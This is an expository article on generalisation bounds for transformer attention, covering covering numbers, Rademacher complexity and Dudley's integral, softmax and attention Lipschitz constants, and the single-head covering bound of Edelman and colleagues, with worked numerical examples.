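# Covering-number bounds on the generalisation of transformer attention, and attention's bias towards sparse functions

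## Generalisation error, covering numbers and the attention layer

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, patches of an image) by repeatedly replacing each token with a weighted average of all of them. Attention is the operation that computes the weights and takes the average. A transformer learns from a finite sample, and a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse it can do on new data than on that sample. One classical way to prove such a bound uses a covering number, which counts the noticeably different functions the network could compute across all allowed values of its learned parameters. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) bounds this number for attention layers with parameters of limited size. It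 also shows that attention with small parameters can pick a few relevant positions out of a long input.

The base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has about 110 million parameters, and people routinely fine-tune it on a few thousand labelled sentences. In practice such models do quite well on new sentences, even though a model with that much freedom could store the label of every training sentence and learn nothing else. A low training loss therefore seems poor evidence of how a model will do on new sentences, and a theorem is needed to explain why transformers generalise. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, still call this a fundamental problem of machine-learning theory and still use covering numbers to address it.

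### The gap, and why one function is not enough

Write x for an input, y for its correct label, and ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction f(x) is. The training sample holds m pairs (x_i, y_i), all independent draws from one distribution. The empirical risk of f is its average loss on those m pairs. The risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh pair from the same distribution. The generalisation gap is the distance between the two:

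gap(f) = | E ℓ(f(x), y) − (1/m) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) |

The words "same distribution" matter. Nothing in this theory covers a model that meets a different kind of data after training.

For a function that somebody fixed before looking at the data, the gap is easy to control. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap(f) ≤ √(log(2/δ) / (2m)).

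With m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.014. The number of parameters in f appears nowhere.

Training, however, picks f because f does well on the sample, so the losses on the sample are no longer independent and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2024) explains. Suppose 1,024 functions each guess ten yes/no labels by flipping coins. On average, one of them gets all ten right, and a procedure that minimises training loss will pick it. Its training error is zero, but its error on new data is one half. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the 1,024 functions individually, but not for the one selected for its low training loss.

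The standard fix is to bound the largest gap over the whole class ℱ of functions that training could return, an approach called uniform convergence. The bound then applies to whichever function training returns. This is a strong requirement, because the bound must also hold for functions in ℱ that no sensible training run would reach.

### From a finite class to a cover

Start with a class of N functions. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several bad events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities. Allow each function a failure probability of δ/N in Hoeffding's inequality, add up, and with probability at least 1 − δ all N functions satisfy

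gap(f) ≤ √(log(2N/δ) / (2m)).

When choosing among N functions, the gap is therefore at most of order √(log N / m). For the coin-flippers (N = 1,024, m = 10, δ = 0.05), the formula gives a bound of 0.73, while the lucky function's true gap is 0.5.

This result already applies to neural networks, because a network in a computer's memory is one of finitely many bit patterns, but it is useless in practice. Sutherland works through the example of a 100-megabyte network, which is small by current standards. It has 800 million bits, so log N is about 555 million. To guarantee, with probability one half, that training finds a network within 20 percentage points of the best one in the class, the bound requires about 28 billion examples. Much of this number comes from counting nearly identical networks separately. If one weight changes by 0.00001, the union bound counts a new function, although the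 two networks make almost exactly the same mistakes.

A cover removes that waste. Choose a finite set of representatives such that every function in ℱ lies within ε of one of them, apply the union bound to the representatives only, and pay for the rounding. If swapping f for its representative changes the loss on any example by at most ε, then the risk moves by at most ε and so does the empirical risk. With N(ε) representatives,

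largest gap in ℱ ≤ 2ε + √(log(2N(ε)/δ) / (2m)).

In the lecture *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, Kakade proves a version of this that allows the class ℱ to be infinite.

The smallest example that shows the mechanism is the class of functions x ↦ wx, with w and x both between −1 and 1. Two such functions with weights w and v differ at x by |w − v|·|x|, which is at most |w − v|. So a grid of weights covers the class if every w lies within ε of a grid point. Each grid point takes care of an interval of length 2ε, the weights fill an interval of length 2, and 1/ε grid points are enough (rounded up). At ε = 0.1 they are −0.9, −0.7, and so on up to 0.9, ten in all. Take the loss to be |wx − y|, capped at 1, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05:

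| ε | Grid points | Rounding cost 2ε | Union-bound term | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.217 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.025 | 0.026 |

The bound depends on the grid's size only through its logarithm, so the extra points in a grid ten times finer add almost nothing to it. The best bound, 0.025, is less than twice the 0.014 for one function fixed in advance, even though the class is infinite.

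Attention needs a slightly more economical definition, which Edelman and colleagues adapt from a 2002 paper by Tong Zhang. Fix m inputs z_1, …, z_m. The covering number of ℱ on this sample at scale ε is the size of the smallest subset of ℱ such that every f in ℱ has a partner f̂ in the subset with

max_i ‖f(z_i) − f̂(z_i)‖ ≤ ε.

The cover only has to be accurate at the m given inputs. In the grid example, if every input in the sample lies between −1/2 and 1/2, five grid points are enough at ε = 0.1, instead of ten. If every input is 0, a single function covers the class. The largest covering number over all samples of size m gives a value that holds whatever the data turn out to be. The maximum over i makes this a strict notion of closeness. Other versions require f and f̂ to be close only on average over the sample. A cover in the strict sense is also a cover in the average sense, so a bound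 on the strict covering number also bounds the average one.

### Random signs and Dudley's integral

A cover on the sample has a drawback. It guarantees that f and f̂ agree on the m training inputs and leaves open how they compare on new ones, so the "2ε" argument breaks for the risk. The usual bridge is the Rademacher complexity. Draw m random signs ξ_1, …, ξ_m, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and measure how well the best function in the class can line up with them:

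Rad(ℱ) = (1/m) E sup_f Σ_i ξ_i f(z_i),

where the expectation is over the signs and "sup" means the largest value over f in ℱ. A class with one function has complexity 0, since fixed values cannot follow random signs. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1. Such a class can fit pure noise.

The connection with the gap comes from an imaginary second sample, which Sutherland calls a ghost sample. Replace the risk by the average loss on m fresh examples, and ask how far this average can lie from the average on the training sample. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other changes nothing statistically. The swap does flip the sign of the i-th difference. Random signs can therefore go into the formula free of charge, and after splitting it into two halves one finds that the expected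 largest gap is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses. Edelman and colleagues use a high-probability version from a 2002 paper by Bartlett and Mendelson. Suppose the loss is at most b and changes by at most L per unit of change in the prediction. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in ℱ satisfies

gap(f) ≤ 4L · Rad(ℱ) + 2b √(log(1/δ) / (2m)).

The right-hand side involves the functions only through their values on the training inputs, which is exactly what a cover on the sample controls.

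What remains is to bound the Rademacher complexity by the covering number. The simple way uses a single scale. Kakade shows that, for predictions between −1 and 1,

Rad(ℱ) ≤ ε + √(2 log N(ε) / m)

for every ε. For attention layers, and for many other classes with bounded weights, the logarithm of the covering number grows like C/ε², where C depends on the class and hardly at all on ε. Put that in, and the second term becomes √(2C/m)/ε. The best choice of ε then gives 2·(2C/m)^(1/4). A fourth root is a poor rate: halving the gap takes sixteen times as much data.

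Dudley's integral, which goes back to 1967, does better by working at all scales at once. Approximate f first by a member of a coarse cover, then correct the approximation with a cover twice as fine, then correct again. The number of possible corrections grows at every step, but each correction is small, so the random signs can gain little from it. Adding up the contributions gives

Rad(ℱ) ≤ c · inf_α ( α + ∫ from α to A of √(log N(ε) / m) dε ),

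where A is the largest absolute value that any f in ℱ can take, c is a constant, and "inf" means the smallest value over α ≥ 0. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, has explicit constants: 4 in front of α and 12 in front of the integral.

Now substitute log N(ε) = C/ε². The integrand is √(C/m)/ε and its integral from α to A is √(C/m)·log(A/α). This blows up as α goes to zero, which is why the formula stops at α and pays α for whatever lies below. Choosing α = √(C/m) gives

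Rad(ℱ) ≤ c √(C/m) · (1 + log(A √(m/C))).

The bounds of Edelman and colleagues rest on the fact that **a log-covering number of C/ε² gives a generalisation gap of at most order √(C/m), up to logarithms.** Halving this bound takes about four times the data. Only C depends on the architecture, so the remaining step for a transformer is to find C. If C is as large as m, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and is vacuous.

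### One head, one layer, one number

An attention head takes a matrix X with T rows and d columns. Row t is a vector x_t that represents token t; T is the context length and d the embedding dimension. For the output at position τ, Edelman and colleagues write

f(X; W_V, W_QK) = σ( W_Vᵀ Xᵀ softmax(X W_QKᵀ x_τ) ).

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The query-key matrix W_QK gives every token t a score s_t = x_τᵀ W_QK x_t, which measures how relevant token t is to position τ. The softmax turns the T scores into positive weights that sum to one:

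a_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The value matrix W_V transforms each token, the head averages the transformed tokens with weights a_t, and an activation function σ acts on each entry of the result. The only assumptions about σ are that σ(0) = 0 and that its output changes by at most L_σ per unit change in its input.

With three tokens and scores 2, 0 and 0, the first token gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two about 0.11 each. If the first score rises to 10, its weight becomes about 0.9999, so the head in effect selects only that token. For inputs of a given size, larger scores need larger weights, so the size of W_QK limits how sharply a head can select. This is one reason the analysis should include the size of the matrices as well as the number of their entries.

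In an actual transformer W_QK is a product W_Q W_Kᵀ of two matrices with d rows and k columns. Only the product affects the output, so the theory merges them. A layer computes the output at all T positions at once, with the same weights at each:

Y = σ( RowSoftmax(X W_Q (X W_K)ᵀ) X W_V ) W_C.

RowSoftmax applies the softmax to each row of the T × T table of scores, and the k × d matrix W_C maps the result back to dimension d. Since Y has the same shape as X, layers can stack. The four matrices hold 4dk parameters, about 2.4 million for d = k = 768, and this count does not depend on the number of tokens. Practical transformers also have positional embeddings, several heads in parallel, residual connections, layer normalisation and feedforward networks. Edelman and colleagues extend the basic argument to include these.

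The output Y is still a matrix, but the loss above takes a single number as its prediction. The usual fix, from BERT, is to add one extra position to the input, the [CLS] token (for "class"), with its own fixed or trainable vector. We keep only the layer's output vector at that position, y_[CLS], and take its inner product with a trainable vector w, which gives the single real number wᵀ y_[CLS]. The class ℱ to cover is the set of all functions of this form, as the weights range over the values the theory allows.

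### Matrix norms and two kinds of bound

"What the theory allows" means limits on matrix norms. The papers on transformers use several, and the differences between them turn out to matter a great deal. Take as an example the matrix M with columns (3, 4) and (0, 1), and beside it the d × d identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is:

| Norm | Definition | M | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector | 5.06 | 1 |
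| Frobenius | square root of the sum of squared entries | 5.10 | √d |
| (2,1) | sum of the Euclidean lengths of the columns | 6 | d |
| (1,1) | sum of the absolute values of the entries | 8 | d |

The norms always come in this order, with the spectral norm the smallest. The (p, q)-norm of a matrix is the q-norm of the list of its columns' p-norms. Conventions about rows and columns vary between papers, and for W_QK Edelman and colleagues apply the (2,1)-norm to the transpose, so that it sums the 2-norms of the rows. Their only assumption about the input is that no token vector is longer than a constant B_X, which does not depend on the number of tokens.

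Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, distinguish two kinds of bound that cover most of the literature. Norm-based bounds have the weight norms as factors and the matrix dimensions only inside a logarithm, whereas parameter-counting bounds have the number of parameters as a factor and the weight norms only inside a logarithm.

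The same class of functions can have both kinds of bound. An example is x ↦ w·x in d dimensions, with w and x of length at most 1. Covering the ball of possible w's with small balls, as in the grid example, gives a log-covering number of at most d·log(3/ε), which is proportional to the number of parameters, d. Zhang's theorem, in the form that Edelman and colleagues quote, gives a bound of roughly 36/ε² times a logarithm that depends on the sample size and 1/ε but not on d. At ε = 0.1 on 10,000 inputs, the first bound is 340 for d = 100 and 3.4 million for d = 1,000,000, while the second is about 49,000 for any d.

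Parameter-counting bounds are therefore tighter for small models and norm-based bounds are tighter for large ones, provided the norms stay small as the model grows. Trauger and Tewari prefer norm-based bounds for this reason, and also because gradient-based training tends to favour solutions of small norm, and small norms barely tighten a bound that has them inside the logarithm. However, Sakai and Imaizumi point out that the (2,1)- and (1,1)-norms typically grow with the width of the model, so a norm-based bound can still depend on the dimension through the norm. For example, the identity matrix has spectral norm 1 at any width, but its (2,1)-norm is 768 at d = 768.

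## How much an attention head's output changes when its weights or its input change

A grid of weights covers the functions x ↦ wx because changing w by a small amount changes wx by at most that amount times |x|. Covering attention heads requires a similar inequality, called a parameter-perturbation bound, which limits how far the output can move when W_QK and W_V change a little and the input X stays fixed. A head averages T tokens, so if small errors on all of them could add up, the bound would grow with T, and so would the cover. Edelman and colleagues avoid this with a property of the softmax.

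### From scores to attention weights

Collect the T scores into a vector s and the attention weights into a vector p = softmax(s). Since log p_i = s_i − log Σ_k exp(s_k), a small rise in one score changes the weights at the rates

∂p_i/∂s_i = p_i(1 − p_i), and ∂p_i/∂s_j = −p_i p_j for j ≠ i.

Each attention weight increases with its own score and decreases when any other score increases. The T × T matrix of these rates of change is the softmax Jacobian, J = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

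The Jacobian has T² entries, but their absolute values have a small sum. Row i contributes p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and p_i Σ_{j≠i} p_j = p_i(1 − p_i) off it. Over all rows this gives 2 Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) = 2(1 − Σ_i p_i²), which is below 2 for any T. To get from rates to actual changes, Edelman and colleagues move from one score vector ŝ to another, s, along a straight line. At every point on the line the weights move at the rate J(s − ŝ), and the absolute entries of that vector add up to at most 2 max_t |s_t − ŝ_t|. Hence

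Σ_t |p_t − p̂_t| ≤ 2 max_t |s_t − ŝ_t|.

The left side sums over all tokens, but the right side depends only on the largest change in any single score. If no score changes by more than 0.01, the attention weights change by at most 0.02 in total, whether the input has ten tokens or a million.

The constant 2 is larger than it needs to be. Row i of the Jacobian has its largest effect when s_i rises and every other score falls, and no single change of the scores can do that for all rows at once. The true worst case takes a few lines. Fix p and let h be a vector of score changes, each between −1 and 1. The total movement Σ_i |(Jh)_i| is a convex function of h, so it is largest at a corner, where every entry of h is +1 or −1. Let q be the total attention weight on the tokens with +1. Then pᵀh = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and since (Jh)_i = p_i(h_i − pᵀh),

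- every token with h_i = +1 gains 2(1 − q)p_i, which comes to 2q(1 − q) for all of them;
- every token with h_i = −1 loses 2q·p_i, which also comes to 2q(1 − q).

The total is 4q(1 − q). Its largest value is 1, at q = 1/2, so the inequality holds with 1 in place of 2:

Σ_t |p_t − p̂_t| ≤ max_t |s_t − ŝ_t|.

A two-token example shows that no smaller constant works. If the scores move from (0, 0) to (δ, −δ), the weights move from (1/2, 1/2) to ((1 + tanh δ)/2, (1 − tanh δ)/2), a total movement of tanh δ. At δ = 0.1 this is 0.0997, while the sharp constant gives a bound of 0.1 and the constant of Edelman and colleagues gives 0.2. The ratio of movement to δ tends to 1 as δ shrinks. For large δ the inequality is loose, because the weights cannot move by more than 2 in total.

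The sharper constant doesn't change how the final bounds depend on T, and those bounds omit constant factors anyway. But the formula 4q(1 − q) also shows which heads are more sensitive to score changes. If one token holds 99% of the attention, the formula is largest at q = 0.99, and the total movement per unit of score change is about 0.04. For a head that splits its attention evenly between two groups of tokens, it is 1.

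The constant depends on the norms used to measure the two changes, so other sources usually give a different number. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the sharp constant is 1/2 whenever the same ℓp norm measures both the scores and the weights. Many earlier papers had used 1 for the Euclidean norm, and at least one had reported 1/4, which is too small. In the two-token example, the scores move by √2·δ and the weights by (tanh δ)/√2 in Euclidean length, so the ratio of weight change to score change tends to 1/2 as δ tends to 0. The covering argument measures the change in scores by its largest absolute entry and the change in weights by the sum of its absolute entries, and the constant for that pair of norms is 1.

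A mixed bound follows from Nair's Euclidean one, but it is much looser. The sum of the absolute values of a vector's T entries can be as much as √T times its Euclidean length, which can be as much as √T times its largest absolute entry. Applying both conversions increases the constant from 1/2 to T/2. For 512 tokens, this gives 256, while the direct calculation gives 1.

### The perturbation bound for one head

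Lemma 4.3 of Edelman and colleagues turns this property of the softmax into a bound for the whole head. Write v_t = W_Vᵀx_t for the transformed tokens, which are called value vectors, and put hats on everything that belongs to the changed weights. Before the activation function, the head computes Σ_t p_t v_t. Adding and subtracting Σ_t p̂_t v_t splits the change in this average into two parts:

Σ_t p_t v_t − Σ_t p̂_t v̂_t = Σ_t (p_t − p̂_t) v_t + Σ_t p̂_t (v_t − v̂_t).

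In the score term, Σ_t (p_t − p̂_t) v_t, the attention weights have moved and the value vectors have not. No value vector is longer than B_V B_X, where B_V limits the spectral norm of W_V and B_X the length of a token. The length of the sum is therefore at most B_V B_X times the total movement of the weights. In the value term, Σ_t p̂_t (v_t − v̂_t), the weights are the same for both and the value vectors have moved. The weights are positive and sum to one, so this is an average of errors, and an average is never larger than the largest thing in it. The activation function multiplies everything by at most L_σ, and the lemma for a transformer head reads

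‖f − f̂‖ ≤ 2 L_σ B_V B_X · max_t |s_t − ŝ_t| + L_σ · max_t ‖v_t − v̂_t‖.

Edelman and colleagues state the bound more generally, for any rule that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. They replace the 2 with a constant C_Norm, which bounds the sum of the absolute entries of that rule's Jacobian.

For example, suppose tokens have length at most 1, B_V = 1 and the activation is ReLU (L_σ = 1). If W_QK changes by a matrix of spectral norm 0.01, each score x_τᵀ W_QK x_t changes by at most 0.01, and the output changes by at most 0.02, or 0.01 with the sharp constant. Changing W_V by 0.01 as well adds another 0.01 to the bound. Tokens ten times as long make the score term a thousand times as large for the same change in W_QK, because the score contains two tokens and the value vector a third.

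The lemma's bound does not depend on T, but it would if the score term were bounded with Euclidean norms throughout. The matrix of T value vectors can have a norm as large as √T·B_V B_X, because all T tokens can point the same way at full length. The softmax contributes a factor of 1/2, and the vector of score errors can be √T times as long as its largest entry. Together these give T/2 in front of the largest score error, where the lemma has 2. To keep the output accurate to ε, the cover would have to fix each score to an accuracy of order ε/T. The log-covering numbers grow like one over the accuracy squared, so the score part would be larger by a factor of order T², and the resulting bound on the generalisation gap would grow in proportion to T. Because the lemma uses the maximum over tokens instead of the sum, a cover only has to be accurate at each of the sample's mT tokens separately.

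The bound on the score term can be tightened. The differences p_t − p̂_t add up to zero, so subtracting the same vector c from every v_t leaves the sum unchanged. The factor B_V B_X could therefore be replaced by the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the value vectors. If all tokens have the same value vector, moving attention between them doesn't change the output, but the lemma's bound still increases. How much an attention head's output changes when its input changes also depends on the spread of the tokens rather than their norms.

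### Changing the input instead

With the weights fixed, the input Lipschitz constant of a head is the smallest K such that, for any two inputs, the outputs differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs. Such constants are useful for showing that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer, and for building invertible networks. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that ordinary attention has no such constant when the token vectors can be arbitrarily long.

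Three one-dimensional tokens show why. Let them be 0, R and −R, set W_QK = W_V = 1 and leave out the activation function. For the output at the first token all three scores are 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. Move the first token to a small number h. The scores become h², hR and −hR, and the output starts to change at the rate

(1 + 2R²)/3.

For R = 1 the rate is 1, for R = 10 it is 67, and for R = 100 it is about 6,667, so no constant K bounds the rate for every R. At R = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.5 changes the output from 0 to 9.9, because nearly all of the attention shifts to the token at R. The term 2R²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. Kim and colleagues' general proof extends this to any number of tokens. When one token is at zero, the rate of change of its output contains the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper limit. The result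 holds for every ℓp norm, for several heads in parallel, and when bias terms are added to the queries and keys. Kim and colleagues expect trouble in training when some tokens are close to zero and others are large.

To fix this, they also proposed scoring a pair of tokens by minus the squared distance between the query and the key. This version is Lipschitz on all inputs, however large their entries, provided that W_Q and W_K are the same matrix. Their bound on its Lipschitz constant still grows with the sequence length T, like log T in the maximum norm and like √T·log T in the Euclidean norm.

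The negative result does not affect the covering argument for a single head, because a cover on the sample compares f(X) with f̂(X) at the same X, not outputs for different inputs. Edelman and colleagues also assume that no token has norm greater than B_X, which rules out the counterexample. Lemma 4.3 needs this assumption because B_X is a factor in its bound.

### Bounded tokens and the length of the sequence

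Dot-product attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) proves this by treating a sequence of tokens as a probability distribution, and the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz. The bounded case is the relevant one in practice because normalisation layers limit the size of tokens.

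The next issue is how the constant depends on T. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for tokens of length at most B_X, a head without an activation function has an input Lipschitz constant of at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖W_QK‖² B_X⁴ (4T + 1) + T ),

where the norms of the matrices are spectral norms and the distance between two sequences is the Frobenius norm of their difference. With all three sizes equal to 1, this is about 39 for 100 tokens and 77 for 400. It grows like √T.

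They also showed that the constant does grow with √T. When W_V is the identity, it is at least √(T − 1)/2 for every T up to 1 + exp(2γB_X²), where γ is a number computed from the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix. In trained BERT and GPT-2 models they found γB_X² to be of the order of 100 to 1,000, which puts the limit on T far above any practical sequence length. Their second upper bound does not depend on T, but it contains the factor exp(2‖W_QK‖B_X²). At ‖W_QK‖B_X² = 100 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, this bound is about 10⁸⁹, so the √T bound is tighter for all practical lengths. Masked attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, satisfies nearly the same √T bound.

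The √T arises because one token can hold almost all of the attention of every other token. If that token moves by a small distance δ, all T outputs move by about δ. The Frobenius norm of the input change is then δ, and that of the output change is about √T·δ.

A worst case is a poor guide to ordinary text, so Castin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which attention can amplify a very small change to a given input. They ran extracts from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset through attention layers of BERT and GPT-2, with sequences of 2 to 100 tokens. The constant grew roughly like T^(1/4), where T is the number of tokens, so sixteen times as many tokens roughly doubled it. On artificial inputs, with one token set apart from a cluster of all the others, it grew like √T, as in the theorem. BERT showed this growth with token vectors of a length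 typical of real text, but a randomly initialised GPT-2 needed vectors of length 100, compared with 27.7 on real text.

In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √T, seemingly because the size of the tokens after normalisation is correlated with sequence length. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds B_X fixed, but it means the assumption that B_X is independent of T should be checked for each model. The bounds of Edelman and colleagues also rest on this assumption.

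Two more recent papers try to get better constants. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) bounds the local constant in terms of the attention weights, through the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian. That norm is close to 1/2 if two tokens share the attention equally, but only 1/T if all T tokens do, so a bound for the worst distribution can be far larger than necessary for the actual one. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) changes the architecture to use Sinkhorn normalisation, which rescales the table of attention weights until the columns sum to one as well as the rows. No token can then receive all the attention of the others, and the bound, in the Frobenius norm, does not depend on the sequence length. However, it includes a factor that is exponential in another constant of the design.

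### Stacked layers need both kinds of bound

In a network with two attention layers, a change to the weights of layer 1 alters the input of layer 2. Let Y be the output of layer 1 and Ŷ its output after the change, and let layer 2 change its own weights at the same time. The total change in the final output is at most the sum of

- the difference between feeding Y and feeding Ŷ to layer 2 with its old weights, and
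- the difference between the old and the new weights of layer 2 when both receive Ŷ.

Lemma 4.3 bounds the change in output due to the new weights. Bounding the change due to replacing Y with Ŷ requires a Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. If the only one available were the √T of Castin and colleagues, each extra layer would multiply the bound by √T.

It does not have to, because the √T comes from the Frobenius norm. Measure the distance between two sequences by the largest distance that any one token has moved, and call it η. At position τ, the change in the score of token t is

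(x_τ − x̂_τ)ᵀ W_QK x_t + x̂_τᵀ W_QK (x_t − x̂_t),

which is at most 2B_X‖W_QK‖η. The sharp softmax constant turns this into a total movement of the attention weights of at most 2B_X‖W_QK‖η. Splitting the output as before, each output vector moves by at most

L_σ B_V (1 + 2B_X²‖W_QK‖) · η.

This bound holds at all T positions at once, for any T. With all the sizes equal to 1, the factor is 3 at any length, while the Frobenius bound for 512 tokens is about 88. In the example with one dominant token, every output moves by δ when the input moves by δ, so the ratio is 1. Both norms give valid bounds, but only the maximum over tokens keeps T out of the bound when layers are stacked, though the factors still multiply from layer to layer.

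The derivation also needs every layer to receive tokens of limited length. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has the same issue when it builds deep transformers from layers with Lipschitz constant 1. The settings that keep an attention layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 depend on the set its inputs come from, so the construction must specify an input set and an output set for each layer.

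Edelman and colleagues keep tokens short with a modified layer normalisation, which shrinks any token longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves shorter ones unchanged. They prove that this never moves two vectors further apart. Ordinary layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. As the review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out, the division magnifies tiny differences without limit when the entries are nearly equal, so ordinary layer normalisation has no Lipschitz constant either. Because Edelman and colleagues use the modified form, their theorem for deep networks applies to a slightly different transformer from the ones in use.

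### Training transformers with a limited Lipschitz constant

All the bounds above depend on the norms of the trained weights, which ordinary training does not keep within any fixed limit. Several groups have tried to enforce one. LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, replaced each component of the transformer with a Lipschitz version, using cosine similarity instead of the dot product, for example, but it did not limit the weight matrices during training.

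In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped the spectral norm of each weight matrix, rescaled for its dimensions, after every training step. They also removed layer normalisation, replaced each residual connection (which adds a layer's input to its output) with a weighted average of the two, and divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Their Lipschitz bounds use the size of the largest token, the same kind of maximum as in the calculation for stacked layers.

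This worked well on small problems. A transformer trained on the text of Shakespeare, with a Lipschitz bound below 2, reached a validation loss of 1.29. A published baseline reached 1.47, despite being larger and training for longer, though its settings were perhaps poorly tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a simple feedforward network to classify images. It matched the baseline's 45% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, compared with the baseline's 7,618.8, and was harder to fool with small changes to the images.

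On internet text, with 145 million parameters, the results were much worse. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly on held-out text:

| Model | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Norm cap 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| LipsFormer | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
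| Norm cap 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Norm cap 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

To match the baseline, the model needed four times the training data and a bound of K = 10²⁶⁴. A generalisation bound of the form K/√m, where m is the number of training examples, would then fall below 1 only when m exceeded about 10⁵²⁸.

This number is an upper limit that combines the worst case of every layer, and the trained network probably behaves far better. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. The constrained models also trained stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture without weight limits diverged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) reports no known transformer with guarantees against input changes as large as those that convolutional networks can withstand, and describes Lipschitz transformers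 as better suited to stabilising training than to certifying robustness.

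## Covering a single attention head: the bound of Edelman and colleagues

Two heads have nearly the same output on a sequence if they give every token nearly the same score and nearly the same value vector (Lemma 4.3). It is therefore enough to cover the score functions and the value maps separately to cover attention heads. Both are linear in their weights, and linear functions have small covers.

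### Pairing two covers

Take m training sequences of T tokens each. Choose a finite set of score matrices such that every allowed W_QK has a partner in the set whose scores differ from its own by at most ε_S, at every token of the sample. Choose a finite set of value matrices that does the same for value vectors, with accuracy ε_V. The cover for the head consists of all pairings of a score matrix from the first set with a value matrix from the second. Any head then has a partner in the cover, and by Lemma 4.3 their outputs differ by at most

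2 L_σ B_V B_X ε_S + L_σ ε_V.

The pairings form a cover at scale ε if this sum is at most ε. The number of pairings is the product of the sizes of the two sets, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. For example, 1,000 score matrices and 500 value matrices make 500,000 heads, and the natural logarithm of that number is 6.9 + 6.2 = 13.1.

Theorem 4.2 of Edelman and colleagues states this with a number α between 0 and 1, the share of the allowed error that goes to the scores:

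log N(heads; ε) ≤ log N(scores; αε / (2 L_σ B_V B_X)) + log N(values; (1 − α)ε / L_σ).

Like Lemma 4.3, the theorem holds for other kinds of attention. The score can be any function of a token and a context vector, and the value map can be any function that lengthens tokens by a bounded factor. To get a bound for attention that scores tokens with a small neural network, one would only have to cover that network.

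Sequence length enters the bound through the number of points at which the two covers on the right must be accurate. Because Lemma 4.3 takes a maximum over tokens, there is one point for each of the mT tokens in the sample. For the value map, the point is the token itself, and for the scores, it is the token paired with the vector x_τ of its sequence. The covers treat all mT points alike, regardless of which tokens came from the same sequence.

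For linear functions, the logarithm of the covering number grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. If it grew in proportion to the number of points, the bound on the gap would contain √(mT/m) = √T and would not shrink with more data.

### One linear function at N points

Zhang (2002), in *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes*, derived such bounds in two ways. One uses a sampling argument known as Maurey's lemma. The other uses mistake bounds from online learning, which limit how many errors a learner can make if it corrects itself after each one. Both ideas are useful for attention, and the second gives the logarithmic dependence on the number of points.

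Let w be a weight vector of length at most B_W, and let x_1, …, x_N be points of length at most B_X. The following procedure builds an approximation ŵ:

1. Start with ŵ = 0.
2. If ŵ·x_i is within ε of w·x_i at every point, stop.
3. Otherwise pick a point x_i where the difference is larger than ε. Add (ε/B_X²)·x_i to ŵ if ŵ·x_i is too small, or subtract it if ŵ·x_i is too large. Go back to step 2.

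Each correction reduces the squared distance between w and ŵ by at least ε²/B_X². That distance starts at no more than B_W² and can't become negative, so the procedure stops after at most k = B_W²B_X²/ε² corrections. A correction is a choice of one of N points and one of two signs. With at most k corrections there are at most (2N + 1)^k possible results, whatever w was. These results form a finite set with a member within ε of every w at all N points, and the logarithm of its size is at most

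(B_W²B_X²/ε²) · log(2N + 1).

The size of the cover is a power with the number of points N in the base and the accuracy in the exponent, so its logarithm depends on N only through log N. The size does not depend on the dimension of w. The approximations are built from the data points, which is allowed because the cover only has to work on the given sample.

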